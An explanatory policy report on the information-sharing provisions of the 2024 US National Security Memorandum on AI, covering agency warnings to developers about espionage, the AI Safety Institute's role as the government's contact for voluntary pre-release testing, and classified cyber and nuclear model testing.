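# Information sharing between US agencies and AI developers under the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

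## What was the 2024 memorandum, and what gap was it meant to close?

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden issued to US government agencies on 24 October 2024. Much of it dealt with the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence, and a smaller part with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The White House wanted agencies to warn these companies about foreign attempts to spy on them or steal from them, and the companies to let government experts test new models before release. President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026.

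Together, the warnings and the tests would carry information both ways between government and industry. This report calls that "two-way" sharing, though the 2024 memorandum does not use the phrase. Because the document was a national security memorandum, it did not require any company to tell the government anything.

### A directive to agencies

Presidents have issued national security directives since Congress passed the National Security Act of 1947, which created the National Security Council. Galvin (2024), in *Overlooked Orders*, describes them as notices telling department heads what the president has decided on a national security matter, usually with orders to follow up. The name changes with the president. Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directives and Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National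 Security and LGBTQI+ Rights*, a note on Biden's directives. Biden used "National Security Memorandum" and Trump used "National Security Presidential Memorandum", so the 2024 text is NSM-25 and its replacement is NSPM-11.

The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) found no substantive difference between the two, because legal force depends on the content of the president's decision rather than the document's heading. It cited a 1945 opinion that gave even a letter from Franklin Roosevelt the force of law. It also concluded that, unless the text provides otherwise, a directive continues to bind agencies after the president who issued it leaves office, until a president acts again.

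That second conclusion mattered a good deal because Biden had 88 days left in office when he issued the 2024 memorandum, and he gave agencies 90 days or more for most of the tasks that had deadlines. Those tasks fell due under his successor, who left them formally in force for more than sixteen months.

Biden addressed the memorandum to 26 officials, from the Vice President to the Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It was not addressed to any company and could not have bound one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Proclamations*, a president has power over private citizens only where the Constitution or a statute grants it. Directives usually affect private parties indirectly, by changing how officials carry out the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* explains. One of Galvin's examples is a 1986 directive in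 which Reagan ordered the Defense and Commerce departments to give the machine tool industry incentives to improve its production base.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) worked on AI companies in the same indirect way. Its order to test at least two frontier models before release is "subject to private sector cooperation", so officials had to ask developers, who could refuse. Section 8 creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that never received a warning had no legal remedy. The same section makes the whole programme depend on money that Congress had yet to provide.

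A directive can also carry a classified annex, which binds agencies as the public text does. Presidents often publish none of a directive, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, criticises this practice in cybersecurity in its *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*. Biden published most of NSM-25 but withheld an annex. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), a senior official said that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". The annex also contained orders, since section 6 of the memorandum requires several agencies to report on their tasks under it. Those orders may well include instructions on foreign spies in the AI industry, so any outside account of what the agencies had to do may be incomplete.

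### Origin and aims

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, called for the memorandum. The order, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered AI policy broadly across the government. Section 4.8 gave two White House officials 270 days to draft a national security memorandum and submit it to the president, so the draft was due in late July 2024. Biden issued the final text about three months after that.

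Section 4.8 specifically called for guidance on how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, and for continued action against adversaries' use of AI to threaten the United States or its allies. It did not mention protecting AI companies from theft or testing their products. Both fit under its general call to address AI's "national security risks", but the memorandum's drafters had some discretion over whether to include them.

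The memorandum has three objectives for the United States: to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to have its agencies harness powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build a stable international framework for governing the technology. The provisions on information sharing come under the first. Biden addressed the memorandum only to officials, but *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists AI companies as one of four intended audiences, alongside the agencies, US allies and US adversaries.

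### Who knew what

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum to officers at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said that many of the great technical advances of the previous 80 years, from nuclear physics to the internet, had grown out of public research, funding and purchasing. Private companies, however, were leading the development of recent AI. A government that pays for a technology and supervises its development knows roughly what the technology can do and where its secrets are kept, but with frontier AI, a few firms held that knowledge.

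A developer knows how it trained a model, how the model performed in internal tests, and where it keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Weights are the obvious target for theft because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The memorandum classes them among "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would greatly lower the cost of recreating or using a model's capabilities. CSIS wrote that it would make little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models that China could take in a cheap espionage campaign.

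AI developers know little about who is trying to steal their work. In section 3.2 of the memorandum, the White House judged that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted the fruits of American AI research, and it listed methods such competitors had used before: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage. Intelligence agencies exist to find out such things as whether a foreign service has picked out an engineer for recruitment or an investor is acting for a government. A developer's security team can find an intruder in its own network, but it can't learn these things from its own logs.

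Knowledge about the misuse of models is similarly split between the government and developers, most plainly in the case of nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone designing a bomb, an examiner needs weapons information that US law keeps secret and that few people at an AI company may see. The government has people with that knowledge, but they can't test an unreleased model until its developer grants access. The memorandum therefore called for testing facilities that could use both secret nuclear data and developers' proprietary models.

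The threat of theft was real. CSIS cited a 2022 breach in which criminals took chip designs, source code and the login details of more than 71,000 employees from Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that two weeks before the memorandum OpenAI had described an attack by groups from China that were trying to steal its information. But neither case shows that an agency had a warning that would have helped. The Nvidia thieves were criminals, not spies, and OpenAI published its account itself. In public, at least, the argument for a gap rested on reasoning about who was in a position to see which threats. That reasoning is sound, but it does not establish how often the agencies had something useful to pass on.

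The White House responded with two measures, announced in the fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). Agencies would give developers timely threat information, and the AI Safety Institute would be industry's main contact in government. Sullivan presented the threat sharing as an extension of work the government already did for other parts of the private sector.

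### The agencies involved

The US intelligence community is a group of 18 organisations that includes the Central Intelligence Agency and parts of the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them through an office called ODNI, which also helps set the community's priorities. Those priorities determine how many people and how much money go into watching a given threat. Sullivan said that threats to the American AI sector would now be a top-tier priority, with more people and money assigned to them.

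The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the 18, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center works to defend AI systems against attack, and the memorandum also assigned it to test, in secret, how far AI models could help with hacking. The memorandum gave nuclear questions to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

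The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than a century. Commerce set up the Institute after the 2023 executive order to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. It collected no intelligence and had no power to regulate, which probably made it an easier partner for companies wary of both. But this also meant that the agency closest to the developers lacked the intelligence agencies' knowledge of espionage threats. The Institute became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in the autumn of 2026.

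### Channels that already existed

AI developers already gave the government information before October 2024, and some of this reporting was compulsory. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as large general-purpose models that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating powerful cyberattacks.

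Here Biden could bind companies because he relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives presidents certain powers over industry for the sake of national defence. Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats";
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
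- how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach the general threshold for a model.

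Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required a company to describe its defences against sophisticated attackers, but did not require officials to tell the company who those attackers were or what they were after. The company's duty ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The other channel was voluntary. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the Institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and the two would do joint research on measuring dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding.

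Under these agreements, the Institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements to their models. The feedback concerned faults in the models, and the announcement did not mention intelligence about foreign threats. So when Biden issued the memorandum, the government had one compulsory and one voluntary way of learning about frontier models. Beyond feedback on their test results, developers had been promised little that was specific to AI.

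### Main dates

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **29 August 2024:** The AI Safety Institute announces its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden issues the 2024 memorandum (NSM-25).
- **20 January 2025:** Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2025:** The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
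- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on classified cyber benchmarking and voluntary government access to some frontier models before release.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump issues the 2026 memorandum (NSPM-11), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25.
- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- **4 October 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence.

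## What were the intelligence agencies told to pass to AI developers?

The published text of the 2024 memorandum does not order any agency to warn an AI developer about a threat to that developer. In it, Biden told officials to review the priority they gave to foreign spying on the AI industry and to list the weak points in the industry's supply chain. He also told several agencies to publish general security guidance. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), issued the same day, says the memorandum directs agencies to give developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information". Such an order may be in the classified annex, or the White House may have overstated what the public text requires.

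### What section 3.2 orders

Most of the provisions on foreign spying are in section 3.2. It begins with a statement of policy that the government will protect the AI intellectual property of American companies, universities and civil society from foreign intelligence threats and, "as necessary", provide "appropriate Government assistance to relevant non-government entities". That assistance could include warning a developer, advising it on vetting staff or helping it secure a data centre. The statement does not specify which kind of assistance to give, name an agency or set a deadline, so an agency head could not tell from it what to do next.

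Section 3.2(b)(i) required the staff of the National Security Council and ODNI to review two documents within 90 days, the President's Intelligence Priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The first sets out what the president most wants the intelligence agencies to find out, and ODNI uses the second to turn those priorities into a ranked list of subjects. The reviewers also had to recommend changes that would help the agencies identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI and to closely related sectors such as chip design. The clause did not require anyone to accept their recommendations.

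Under section 3.2(b)(ii), ODNI had 180 days to identify "critical nodes in the AI supply chain" and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The memorandum does not define "critical node", but the term usually means a point on which many others depend, such as a factory that makes most of the supply of a component. ODNI had to work with the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and to continue the work after the deadline.

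The order to make the list is unconditional, but the order to act on it leaves the agencies some discretion. They "shall take all steps, as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" to reduce the risks. An official could have cited this clause to justify the obvious step of telling a company that foreign spies had a plausible way into its systems, or to justify keeping the list secret and reducing the risk some other way.

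The rest of section 3.2 concerns foreign actors who acquire technology more openly, for example through rules that require a company to transfer technology or store its data in the foreign country. The memorandum says that the government "must guard against these risks", again without naming an agency. It then says that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, "shall, as appropriate, consider" whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to proprietary information about AI, such as training techniques or hardware advances. A developer might infer from the committee's questions that officials distrusted an investor, but only once the committee was examining a deal between the two.

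### Guidance for everyone

Section 3.3(h)(ii) is the published order closest to sharing threat information. It requires four bodies to publish unclassified guidance on known AI cybersecurity vulnerabilities and threats: the Defense Department, the FBI, the NSA's AI Security Center, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. The guidance also had to cover how to avoid, detect and reduce these problems while training and deploying models, and how to build AI into other software. The agencies had to do this "where appropriate", with no deadline.

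Foreign intelligence services can read public guidance, so an agency can't include anything that would reveal what it knows about those services. It can use guidance to advise every company to limit how many people can copy a model's weights, but not to warn one company that an engineer it has just hired reports to a foreign government. Such a warning would be counterintelligence information, and section 3.3(h)(ii) covers only cybersecurity. Even a full set of publications would therefore have given developers only part of what the fact sheet described.

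### What an intelligence priority changes

A higher priority brings extra people and money, which matter because intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can study. Suppose the NSA already intercepts a foreign security service's messages, and some of them mention an American AI company. If AI theft is a low priority, those messages may go untranslated while linguists translate messages about missile programmes. When it is a high priority, someone looks for them, an analyst writes a report, and the agency may seek new sources on the same subject.

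The readers of that report are government officials. Before the company hears of a threat, an official has to decide to share the information, and the agency that collected it has to agree on a version that does not expose its source. The agency may refuse with good reason. If the company dismisses a spy or closes a hole in its network, the foreign intelligence service may realize it was being monitored. The agency may also learn more by watching an operation than by ending it. A higher intelligence priority therefore makes the government more likely to know about a threat, but does much less to ensure that the targeted company finds out.

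Less than six months before the AI memorandum, Biden signed a directive on power grids, water systems and other vital services, the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), known as NSM-22. It lists better intelligence collection on threats to infrastructure and faster sharing of intelligence, including with the private sector, as separate objectives. Under NSM-22, the federal agency responsible for each sector "shall" exchange information and intelligence directly with that sector's owners and operators, "as appropriate" and in coordination with the intelligence community.

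At a press briefing, National Security Council official Caitlin Durkovich likewise said that NSM-22 directs the intelligence community to "collect, produce and share" intelligence with those owners and operators, according to Federal News Network. In section 3.2 of the AI memorandum, Biden ordered work on collection and analysis but gave no matching order to share intelligence.

### Who could have noticed a failure

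The wording of each provision also determined who could tell whether officials had carried it out.

| Provision | Strength of the order | Due | Who could have noticed a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2(a): assist non-government entities | Policy only; "as necessary" | No date | Nobody, since no agency had a set task |
| 3.2(b)(i): review intelligence priorities | "Shall", without conditions | 22 January 2025 | National Security Council staff, ODNI and the White House |
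| 3.2(b)(ii): list critical nodes and threats to them | "Shall", without conditions | 22 April 2025, then continuing | ODNI, the five departments and the White House |
| 3.2(b)(ii): reduce those risks | "Shall", but "as appropriate" | Continuing | The same agencies; a company could judge only its own dealings with them |
| 3.2(d)(i): weigh access to AI secrets in foreign investments | "Shall", but "as appropriate" | Continuing | The committee; the parties to a deal might guess |
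| 3.3(h)(ii): publish security guidance | "Shall", but "where appropriate" | No date | Anyone, though nobody could call it late |

The main check was a set of reports required by section 6. By 21 July 2025, within 270 days of the memorandum, seven bodies, including ODNI and the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, had to report to the president in detail on what they had done. They then had to do so every year for at least five years. The CIA, the NSA and two other intelligence agencies had to send their reports to ODNI, which would attach them in full to its own. Section 6 does not require anyone to publish these reports or send them to Congress.

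The Justice Department and Homeland Security are not on the list. Justice's absence is notable because its FBI investigates foreign spying inside the United States and would be a natural agency to warn a company. ODNI reported on behalf of all 18 intelligence elements, so its report should have covered the intelligence work of both departments. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, is not an intelligence element, and section 6 required no report on its share of the public guidance.

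Developers were badly placed to notice if an agency failed to warn them. A company that received no warning would not know whether no foreign service was after its models, the agencies had missed one that was, or an analyst had described the threat in a report the company would never see. Outsiders also had to rely on what the government chose to disclose to tell whether officials had met the deadlines for the secret work.

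### The order in the fact sheet

According to the fact sheet, the memorandum "directs relevant U.S. Government entities" to give developers the threat information they need to keep their inventions secure, and makes collection on competitors' operations against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority". Neither provision is in the published text, which orders a review of intelligence priorities but does not set any.

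Outside analysts did not identify an order to give developers threat information either. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, listed the memorandum's cybersecurity provisions by section number. The list includes the review of priorities, the critical nodes, foreign investment and the unclassified guidance, but no such order. CSIS wrote that the memorandum extended American counterintelligence work to the main companies in the AI industry, but it relied on Sullivan's speech, not the memorandum's text, to explain what this would mean in practice.

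An order to warn developers could be in the memorandum's classified annex. The White House said the annex dealt mainly with adversary threats and gave agencies tasks, and section 1 of the memorandum lists countering adversaries' use of AI as one of the annex's subjects. Maher Bitar, a senior National Security Council official, had said in June 2024 that part of the memorandum would remain classified.

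The fact sheet gives some reason to think that it draws on the annex. It says that the memorandum directs actions to "track and counter" adversaries' development and use of AI. The published sections order no such actions, and section 1 leaves countering adversaries' use to the annex. If the White House summarised secret orders in that sentence, it may have done the same in the sentence on espionage. The annex would be a sensible place for a decision to raise an intelligence priority, because governments rarely publish what their spies are looking for.

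The reason for keeping an order to inform developers secret is less clear. The White House announced the order in a press document and had openly published a similar one in NSM-22. The public text of Trump's replacement for the AI memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also mentions sharing threat intelligence with companies. The annex might have named the agencies, companies or foreign operations involved, and the drafters might have kept the order with those details, but this is a guess. The one example given in section 1, countering an adversary's use of AI, also differs from stopping an adversary from stealing it.

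The fact sheet could instead be a loose summary of the public provisions. Read together, the assistance policy, the duty to reduce supply-chain risks and the guidance on cyber threats could suggest that agencies were supposed to keep developers informed. That is a reasonable account of what Biden wanted, but it goes further than what he ordered. The assistance policy names no agency, so the fact sheet's word "directs" is too strong, and neither section 3.2 nor section 3.3(h)(ii) mentions counterintelligence information.

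The White House may instead have overstated what it had done. Fact sheets are written to make a policy sound decisive, and this one also describes the AI Safety Institute as industry's main contact in government without the limits that the memorandum puts on that role. If so, the fact sheet presented a review of intelligence priorities as a new top priority, and a policy of assistance as an order to inform developers.

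### What the drafters said

Sullivan's remarks are the best evidence that the fact sheet did not overstate the memorandum. Speaking on the record to military and intelligence officers, he said that it "directs people across government, like so many of you" to work more closely with AI developers and give them this information. It would be odd to tell officers that they had orders if they had none. But his wording is very close to the fact sheet's, and both came from the White House on the same day. They probably share a draft, so his remarks are not independent confirmation. He also did not say which clause he meant.

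Other officials who discussed the memorandum did not repeat the claim. The two senior officials on the White House press call described the annex, the AI Safety Institute and the rules for the government's own use of AI, but did not mention an order to warn companies. In December 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, took questions at a CSIS event, published as *International AI Policy* (2024). Asked about the memorandum's purpose, he talked about a technology that the government had neither funded nor controlled, and about the need to bring general-purpose models into national security work. He said the government offered developers its expertise in subjects such as biology, which they could draw on through voluntary testing. These omissions are only weak evidence against the claim, because nobody asked the officials about warnings and they could not have discussed a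 secret order in public.

The top-tier priority probably comes from the annex, because the public text orders only a review and Sullivan described the decision as already made. The evidence on the order to inform developers is more evenly divided. The order may be in the annex, but the public provisions are close enough to it that a press writer could have written the sentence from them alone.

The annex would settle the question. If it orders named agencies to inform developers, the fact sheet was accurate. If it deals only with adversaries' use of AI, the White House described an order it had not given. ODNI's first report under section 6, if ODNI wrote one, would be almost as good, because it had to account for every task in the public text and the annex. An internal FBI or NSA instruction that cited the memorandum as the reason for contacting AI companies would also be strong evidence.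 A developer's account of receiving a warning would not be strong evidence, because agencies were already warning other American companies about threats before Biden signed the memorandum.

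## What was the AI Safety Institute made the contact for?

The 2024 memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI developers for the voluntary testing of frontier models and for passing on any official finding that a model was dangerous. The fact sheet described a wider role, and many news sites and law firms repeated that description. The published text did not direct developers to the Institute if they suspected a foreign intelligence service of stealing their work.

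### The testing role

In section 3.3(c), the White House named the Commerce Department, acting through the Institute, as the "primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers". The purpose of that contact was "to facilitate voluntary pre- and post-public deployment testing" of frontier models for safety, security and trustworthiness. The memorandum loosely defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments. Unlike the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, this definition has no threshold for computing power, so the Institute had some freedom to decide which companies to approach.

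The Institute also had to build a lasting capacity to lead unclassified tests of AI models before their release, on behalf of the whole government. The tests had to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. Where appropriate, they also had to cover risks to privacy, free expression and other rights.

Section 3.3(e)(iv) gives the Institute a second contact role. If the Institute or any other agency determines that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", the Institute is the government's main channel for telling the developer about the finding and recommending ways to reduce the risk. An agency might reach such a finding without testing the model, for instance after learning that criminals were already using it.

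The memorandum made the Institute the primary contact only for testing and dangerous capabilities, so a developer could expect to hear from several other parts of the government as well. Section 4.1(e)(iv) directed the Defense Department and ODNI to seek regular contact with AI companies and investors to learn about new capabilities that mattered to national security. Section 3.3(h) directed eight bodies, including the NSA, to pursue research partnerships with industry and others where appropriate.

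### The broader role in the fact sheet

According to the White House fact sheet, the memorandum made the Institute the "primary port of contact in the U.S. Government" for "U.S. industry". This phrase does not limit the contact to testing, though the preceding sentence, about Americans needing to know when they can trust AI systems, may suggest that limit. "U.S. industry" also covers far more companies than the developers of frontier models.

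On the White House press call, a senior official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the Institute and described the Institute as the "primary port of call for U.S. AI developers". The official gave guidance on safe development and agreements to test models before release as two examples of its work. Both fit the narrower role in section 3.3.

Much of the coverage left out the limit. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* opened with the fact sheet's phrase, and FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* called the Institute the "official point of contact for the private sector". GZERO Media (2024) described the role in similarly general terms. The law firm Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024) quoted the memorandum itself but stopped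 just before "to facilitate". Mondaq's legal summary, *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*, attributed the fact sheet's phrase to the memorandum and then listed testing as an additional task for the Institute.

Other accounts limited the role to testing and evaluation. CSIS wrote that the Institute was the main contact "when it comes to AI testing and evaluation activities", and CPO Magazine described the role in almost the same way. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, referred to a contact "for AI evaluations" in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024).

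A company would have gone to different places depending on which version it followed. Suppose a developer wants to bring in a foreign engineer, sell a model to the Army and report a suspicious approach made to one of its staff. Under the fact sheet's wording, it could start with the Institute for all three. The memorandum gave the Institute no part in visas, military purchasing or dealing with foreign spies.

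### What passed between whom

The table lists the main flows of information in section 3.3(c) to (g). The dates count from 24 October 2024.

| From | To | What passes | When | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Institute | Access to a model before or after release | Institute to seek tests of at least two unreleased models by 22 April 2025 | Yes, for the developer |
| Developer | NSA or Energy Department | Access to a model for classified tests | No date for the developer | Yes, for the developer |
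| Institute | Developer, national security adviser and, "as appropriate", other agencies | Risks found in the pre-release tests and ways to reduce them | No set number of days | No; the Institute must share them |
| Institute, for any agency | Developer | A finding that a model could significantly harm public safety, with advice | No date | The Institute is the main channel; the developer may ignore the advice |
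| Any agency that runs or funds AI safety tests | Institute | Test results | Within 30 days of finishing | No, but secrecy rules apply |
| Institute | Developers generally | Guidance on testing and managing risks | 22 April 2025 | The Institute must issue it; developers may ignore it |
| Institute | President, through the national security adviser, and other agencies "as appropriate" | Summary of test findings, fixes and the quality of the methods | 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | No |
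| Energy Department | President, through the national security adviser | Summary of nuclear and radiological tests, with any corrective action needed | 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | No |

Section 3.3(e)(i) is ambiguous about when the Institute must share its feedback. It requires feedback on the risks the Institute found "and any appropriate mitigations prior to deployment". The last three words could mean that the feedback must arrive before release, or only that it should cover fixes the developer could make before release. The law firm Covington took the first reading, which makes more sense because advice on preparing a model for release is of little use afterwards.

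The clause on dangerous models has a larger gap, because it names the Institute as the channel through which the government "communicates such findings" but does not order any agency to communicate them. For the pre-release tests, Biden did give such an order, writing that the Institute "shall share feedback" with the developer. If the NSA found a danger on its own, the memorandum specified whom it should go through, and Biden probably assumed that the agency would want the developer to know.

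The 30-day rule covered every agency that conducted or funded safety testing, and it was meant to let the Institute see testing across the government. But agencies had to apply it "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". An agency with a classified result could therefore send only the conclusion, or possibly nothing if no one at the Institute had the right clearance.

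The guidance to developers was the only flow in the table meant for the whole industry. It had to cover how to measure whether a model could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or automated hacking, how to prevent misuse, and how to check that the safeguards worked. It also had to address social harms such as harassment and impersonation. Covington noted that NIST had already published a first draft of related guidelines in July 2024. The Institute had the same April deadline to develop or recommend ways of measuring models' general abilities in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning.

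### Who tested what

The White House assigned the Institute to lead unclassified testing on every subject except nuclear risk, and gave classified testing to other agencies.

In an unclassified hacking test, a tester might ask a model to break into a practice network built from ordinary software. The tester doesn't need to know any state secrets and can show the developer exactly what happened. In a classified test, the questions, the correct answers or the standard of comparison is secret, as when testers check a model's advice on nuclear weapons against secret weapons data.

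Researcher Caleb Withers gave another reason for classified tests in *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Good data on a specific task can greatly improve a model's performance, and governments hold much of the data that matters for national security. A foreign government that obtained a model could train it further on its own secret data, so testing only the version sold to the public could understate the danger.

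The NSA's AI Security Center had until 21 February 2025 to develop the capability for "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a model, if misused, could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Institute also tested for hacking risks in its unclassified work, so the same model could go through two cyber tests. The memorandum did not require the NSA to test a particular number of models, so the NSA could meet the deadline by having the capability ready.

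For nuclear and radiological risks, the Energy Department had the same deadline but a weaker order, since it only had to "seek to develop" the capability. Its other instructions were more detailed. The department, working mainly through the NNSA, had to set up facilities for both classified and unclassified tests. It needed automated tests, a way for human experts to probe a model directly, and the technical and legal means to move a company's model into the facilities quickly and safely. By 22 April 2025, it had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. The tests had to cover the model as supplied and, where appropriate, a version trained further to improve its performance. The department then had up to 30 more days to share the results, so the Institute might wait up to 60 days after the developer handed over the model.

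The Energy Department's yearly assessment also had to recommend any action needed to prevent disclosure of "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law that protects secret nuclear weapons information. If a company's model revealed such information, any legal duty on the company would come from that law, not from the memorandum.

Classified tests for chemical and biological weapons were to come later. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Institute had to agree on a roadmap for them by 22 May 2025. By 21 July 2025, the Energy Department had to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run them. Homeland Security had to supply threat information, judge whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes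 Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats, in coordination with other agencies, but this overstates its part. All three bodies were responsible for the roadmap, the Energy Department had the facilities, and the Institute was already leading the unclassified tests.

The slower pace may reflect a diplomatic risk. Testers may have to study how to make a pathogen more dangerous to find out whether a model can help someone do it, and another country could mistake this work for a weapons programme. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) noted that the roadmap had to include safeguards against that misunderstanding.

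Section 3.3(g) also contains several tasks that had less to do with frontier developers:

- By 21 June 2025, agencies building AI systems on biological and chemical data had to support work on biosecurity, such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA.
- Agencies releasing such models to the public had to follow the Institute's safety guidance where feasible.
- By 22 April 2025, the National Science Foundation had to try to bring universities and scientific publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing risky biological and chemical models.
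- By 17 April 2026, White House offices had to issue guidance on the benefits and risks of biological and chemical research done on computers.

Under section 3.3(d), the Institute was not responsible for judging whether a model suited the government's national security work. An agency considering buying a model could test it for that purpose, even before its public release. The Army, for example, might reject a model as unreliable even if the Institute had found that it gave little help to terrorists.

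### A worked example

Suppose a fictional developer, Halden, plans to release a model on 14 April 2025. On 3 March it voluntarily gives the Institute access. The Institute's testers ask the model to look for flaws in common software, and by 17 March they find that the model can take control of a widely used office router with almost no human help.

The Institute must share this result with both Halden and the national security adviser, and with other agencies "as appropriate", which here would surely include the NSA. The memorandum doesn't specify how many days the Institute has, but on Covington's reading it must tell Halden before 14 April. The Institute advises Halden to delay the release, train the model to refuse such requests, and let the testers try to get around the refusals.

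The Institute still doesn't know how much the model would help a skilled attacker, because that depends partly on secret knowledge of what attackers can already do. Halden agrees to let the NSA run a classified test. The NSA finishes it on 31 March and concludes that the model would greatly speed up an attack on a telephone network. The NSA has until 30 April, 16 days after the planned release, to give the Institute its results. Officials who took the danger seriously would share them sooner, but the NSA could wait until after the release and still meet its deadline.

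Suppose the NSA sends a short unclassified conclusion on 4 April. The two agencies agree that the model could significantly harm public safety, and the Institute tells Halden this and advises it on reducing the risk. Halden learns the conclusion, but probably not how the NSA reached it. Without that information, its engineers may find it hard to fix the fault, or to dispute the result if they think it is wrong.

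If Halden accepts the advice, it postpones the release, adds safeguards and invites the Institute to test again. If it declines, it can release the model on 14 April as planned. The memorandum gives the Institute no power to stop the release or fine the company. The national security adviser already knows about the danger and could call Halden's chief executive or ask government lawyers whether some other law applies. Agencies could refuse to buy the model, and the Institute could keep testing the public version.

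By 21 July 2025, the Institute must send the president a summary of its findings for the year, including whether it thought a fix was necessary and how well any fix worked. It does not have to name Halden or publish anything. Section 3.3(c) to (g) also does not require any agency to warn the router manufacturer, although the manufacturer could repair the flaw and protect its customers whatever Halden decided.

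Halden could also have refused at the start. The Institute would then have had to wait for the public release, and the model's users might have been the first to discover what it could do to a router.

### What developers owed

Under the memorandum, developers owed the government nothing. The word "voluntary" appears four times in section 3.3(c) alone, and it covers the classified tests as well as the unclassified ones. A company did not have to:

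- offer a model, or offer its best one;
- disclose the results of its own tests;
- wait for the government's results before release;
- report a theft, or say what it had changed since the last test.

Biden accordingly ordered the Institute only to "pursue" tests of at least two models, so it would arguably have complied even if it had asked two companies and both had refused.

On the press call, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' safety commitments binding. A senior official replied that the administration was working with Congress on regulatory proposals, and that the memorandum was about "making commitments ourselves as a government". The Future of Life Institute praised the AI Safety Institute's larger role but urged the government to move from voluntary commitments to mandatory requirements.

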